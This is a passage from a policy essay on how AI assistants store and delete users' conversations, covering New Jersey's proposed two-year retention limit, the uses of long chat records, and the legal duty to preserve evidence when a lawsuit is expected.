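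*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* proposes warning users before they reveal something that would let the software draw a sensitive inference. Warnings are easy to add, and some already exist. IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* singles out Gemini for telling users not to enter "any data you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". Gemini's warning is honest, but it makes the user choose between privacy and help. A person in a crisis might read such a warning and say nothing, and going without help could be far more dangerous for them than a subpoena.

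By default, a general assistant should probably save ordinary preferences freely, delete sensitive conversations within days unless the user chooses to keep them, and store no inferences about character or motive. These limits should be enforced in code, because Feng and colleagues found that some systems rely on instructions that a model can ignore. Ruth could still decide to keep a record of her panic attacks, ideally after learning that a court might order her to hand it over.

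### New Jersey's two-year limit

Legislators could set limits instead of leaving them to companies. New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would generally prevent chatbot providers from keeping chat logs for more than two years. It would also ban the sale of logs and restrict their use for advertising, training and profiling. Giella (2026) reports in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* that each violation would carry a $5,000 penalty and that affected users could sue for their losses.

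The bill, A5607, is based on the People-First Chatbot model bill, which EPIC wrote with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay for states to adopt. The model bill treats chatbots as products, so under the New Jersey version a provider could be liable for an injury even if it had taken all reasonable care. Sponsors introduced it on 5 October 2026, and a committee approved it two weeks later, five to one with one abstention. In mid-November the bill was waiting in the Assembly Appropriations Committee, and neither chamber had voted on it.

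Under a two-year limit, Ruth's provider would delete the oldest three of her five years of conversations. That wouldn't help her against the landlord, whose dispute is recent, but it could keep a bad winter years ago out of a custody case. The limit would protect her much less if it covered transcripts but not what the software derived from them. The provider could then delete a three-year-old conversation and keep the sentence the software wrote about her drinking. IAPP describes a company that already treats the two differently. It may keep a flagged conversation for up to two years but the conversation's safety scores for seven.

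The restrictions on training could matter more than the deadline, because the California Court of Appeal ruled against Snap and Meta on the ground that they used customers' messages for their own purposes. If a state forbids a provider to train on chats or sell them, the provider has a better claim to the Stored Communications Act's protection. A state privacy law could therefore strengthen Ruth's federal protection against civil subpoenas.

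### What people lose when an assistant forgets

Medical advice often improves with a long record. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes a traveller who needed vaccinations. A nurse suggested four, ChatGPT added a fifth because of lab results the traveller had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research in which what a chatbot had learned about its users helped it give effective health advice, particularly to women in places with struggling public health systems and long waits. It also warns that more context gives an assistant more chances to misread what somebody needs. A dated list of Ruth's panic attacks would be more useful to a new doctor than her recollection of them, and safer to keep than a summary of her state of mind.

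People who use AI companions can value the record for its own sake. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) describes several users who feared losing their data more than having a company collect it. A rule that deletes everything after two years would be hard on them, so users should be able to download their records or ask the provider to keep them longer.

Victims of abuse may need old records as proof. They can't easily judge in advance which entries will matter, and automatically deleting "relationship" conversations after a set time would remove the ones they need. Before deleting anything, an assistant that recognises descriptions of abuse should offer to send a copy somewhere the abuser can't reach. It should offer this only when the victim is likely to be alone, because the offer could be dangerous.

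Old records also help people hold providers to account. The lawsuits over the deaths of Adam Raine and Suzanne Adams depend on what ChatGPT wrote over many months. A5607 would make such cases easier to win, but it would also let some of the evidence disappear. New Jersey generally gives an injured person two years to sue, so a family that filed near the deadline might find the earliest conversations gone. For a child, the two years usually start at 18. A girl harmed by a chatbot at 14 could sue at 19, three years after the provider had deleted its copy. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring the provider to keep a sealed copy when a user or family reports serious harm, and to open it only under a court order.

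### When routine deletion becomes destruction of evidence

Deleting records on a schedule is normally legal, even if one purpose is to keep them from future opponents. In *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005), the US Supreme Court said that businesses commonly adopt such policies partly to keep information from others, including the government, and that following a valid policy isn't ordinarily wrongful. Andersen was the accounting firm for Enron, an energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal, and Andersen's staff had shredded documents as investigators approached. The Court overturned the firm's conviction because the jury instructions had not required proof that the firm knew it was doing wrong.

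The duty to preserve evidence overrides such a schedule once a person expects a lawsuit, as a federal judge in New York held in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003). Suppose Ruth sets health conversations to expire after a week, and the landlord's letter arrives on 1 June. If she expects to claim that his threats caused her panic attacks, she must stop the relevant conversations from expiring on 2 June. FENCE's default setting would give her less than a day to act.

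The duty to preserve evidence may begin before any letter arrives, because the person who plans to sue usually knows first. If Ruth asks her assistant in March how custody works and which lawyer to hire, a judge could decide that she already expected a case. That conversation might be the best evidence that she did, and it would also be due to expire.

Motive matters more in criminal law. Section 1519 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime, with a maximum sentence of twenty years, to destroy a record in order to obstruct a federal investigation or a bankruptcy case, even if neither has begun. Tom probably committed no crime if his chats about money expired under a setting he chose long before he got into debt. But if he turned the setting on the week before he filed for bankruptcy, prosecutors would ask why, and it would be a poor excuse that the chats were deleted automatically.

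Every assistant that deletes on a schedule should therefore have a switch that pauses deletion. Ruth should be able to limit the pause to a subject and a period, so that she can save conversations about the leak without saving everything else. The pause should also freeze a dated copy of the memory summary. When she pastes in a letter threatening to sue, the software could warn her that she may need to stop deleting. It shouldn't pause deletion without asking her, since that would preserve her secrets based on a guess about the law.

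Providers need the same discipline for claims against themselves. A company that learns a user has died after months of conversations with its chatbot should expect a lawsuit, and can't let the 30-day deletion timer run on that account. A retention law such as A5607 should let the company keep those records until the case ends, but only for the case, so that a lawsuit over one death doesn't justify storing everyone's chats indefinitely.
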